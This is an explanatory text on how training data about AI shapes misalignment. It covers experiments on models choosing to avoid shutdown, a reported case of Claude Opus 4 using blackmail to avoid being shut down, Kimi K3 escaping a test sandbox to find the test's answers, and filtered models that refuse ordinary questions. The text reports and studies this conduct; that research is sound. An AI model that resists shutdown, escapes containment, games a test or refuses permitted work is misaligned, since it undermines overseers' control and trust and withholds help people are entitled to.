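Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each version then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written extra training documents about the situations in only some of the questions.

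| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations in the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though they made up only about 1 per cent of the data. Many of them described an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, a situation that hardly ever appeared in the filtered model's training data. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because choosing at random would score 50 per cent, and the added documents had no effect in the other situations.

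All four models then had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When prompted to behave well, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They trained only one small model of each kind, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in real work.

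In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained versions of Claude on fake articles and blog posts about Claude's own behaviour. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by AI Futures Project, calls this the clearest example of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. The group still expects the problem to shrink as developers put more of their computing power into the later stages of training, which should then do more to shape a model's values.

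Anthropic takes the problem more seriously. In a 2025 test, its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. A critic argues in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* that the company's research did not show this. Stories about admirable AI were not the most effective remedy in that research.

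Filtering the examples used in later training has had mixed results. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) removed examples that seemed likely to make a model misbehave, which often helped on multiple-choice tests but had no clear benefit in tests of behaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on records of an AI agent that had instructions to misbehave. The models still picked up the agent's tendencies when the researchers removed every harmful action from the records, and the researchers could not identify what in the remaining text caused this.

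### Ignorance that the agent did not choose

In the card game, Anna wanted to wear a blindfold because Ben's response to it benefited her. A model that lacks facts about viruses usually gains nothing from its ignorance, though other people benefit. If a missing fact would help with its task, the model has the usual reason to look for it. Builders therefore cannot rely on a model to keep itself ignorant the way Anna would.

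One example is from August 2026, when Kimi K3 used a configuration flaw during a UK cybersecurity test to get out of its closed test environment and onto the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin reports that the model went to find the test's answers.

A model may also infer what its builders left out. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a model cannot produce information missing from its original training data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This may be true of an isolated fact, such as a date, but GPT-2's French and K3.1 Pro's hacking suggest that the claim is too strong for skills. The paper mainly warns that governments could use the same filters to suppress facts they dislike. If they filtered public data, they could even affect models whose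 developers didn't know about the filtering.

Imposed ignorance has one advantage over the chosen kind. Unlike Anna's blindfold, it works whether or not anyone else knows about it.

But a filtered model may be unable to detect that it is missing anything, while an agent that leaves a safety report unopened at least knows that the report exists. For example, a laboratory's AI assistant that was never trained on which chemicals form a poison when combined might approve an order that a better-informed assistant would have flagged.

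Some studies have found that models trained without toxic text are easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this finding applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model may need to understand to avoid. They argue that precise scientific knowledge is different because a model that lacks it cannot supply it even if it tries.

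Rathi and Radford tested whether models could learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of their training data. After training to refuse medical questions, the model whose original data had medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

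Rathi and Radford think the successful model learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar, which is easier than recognising danger. Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions about strokes while refusing those about epidemics.
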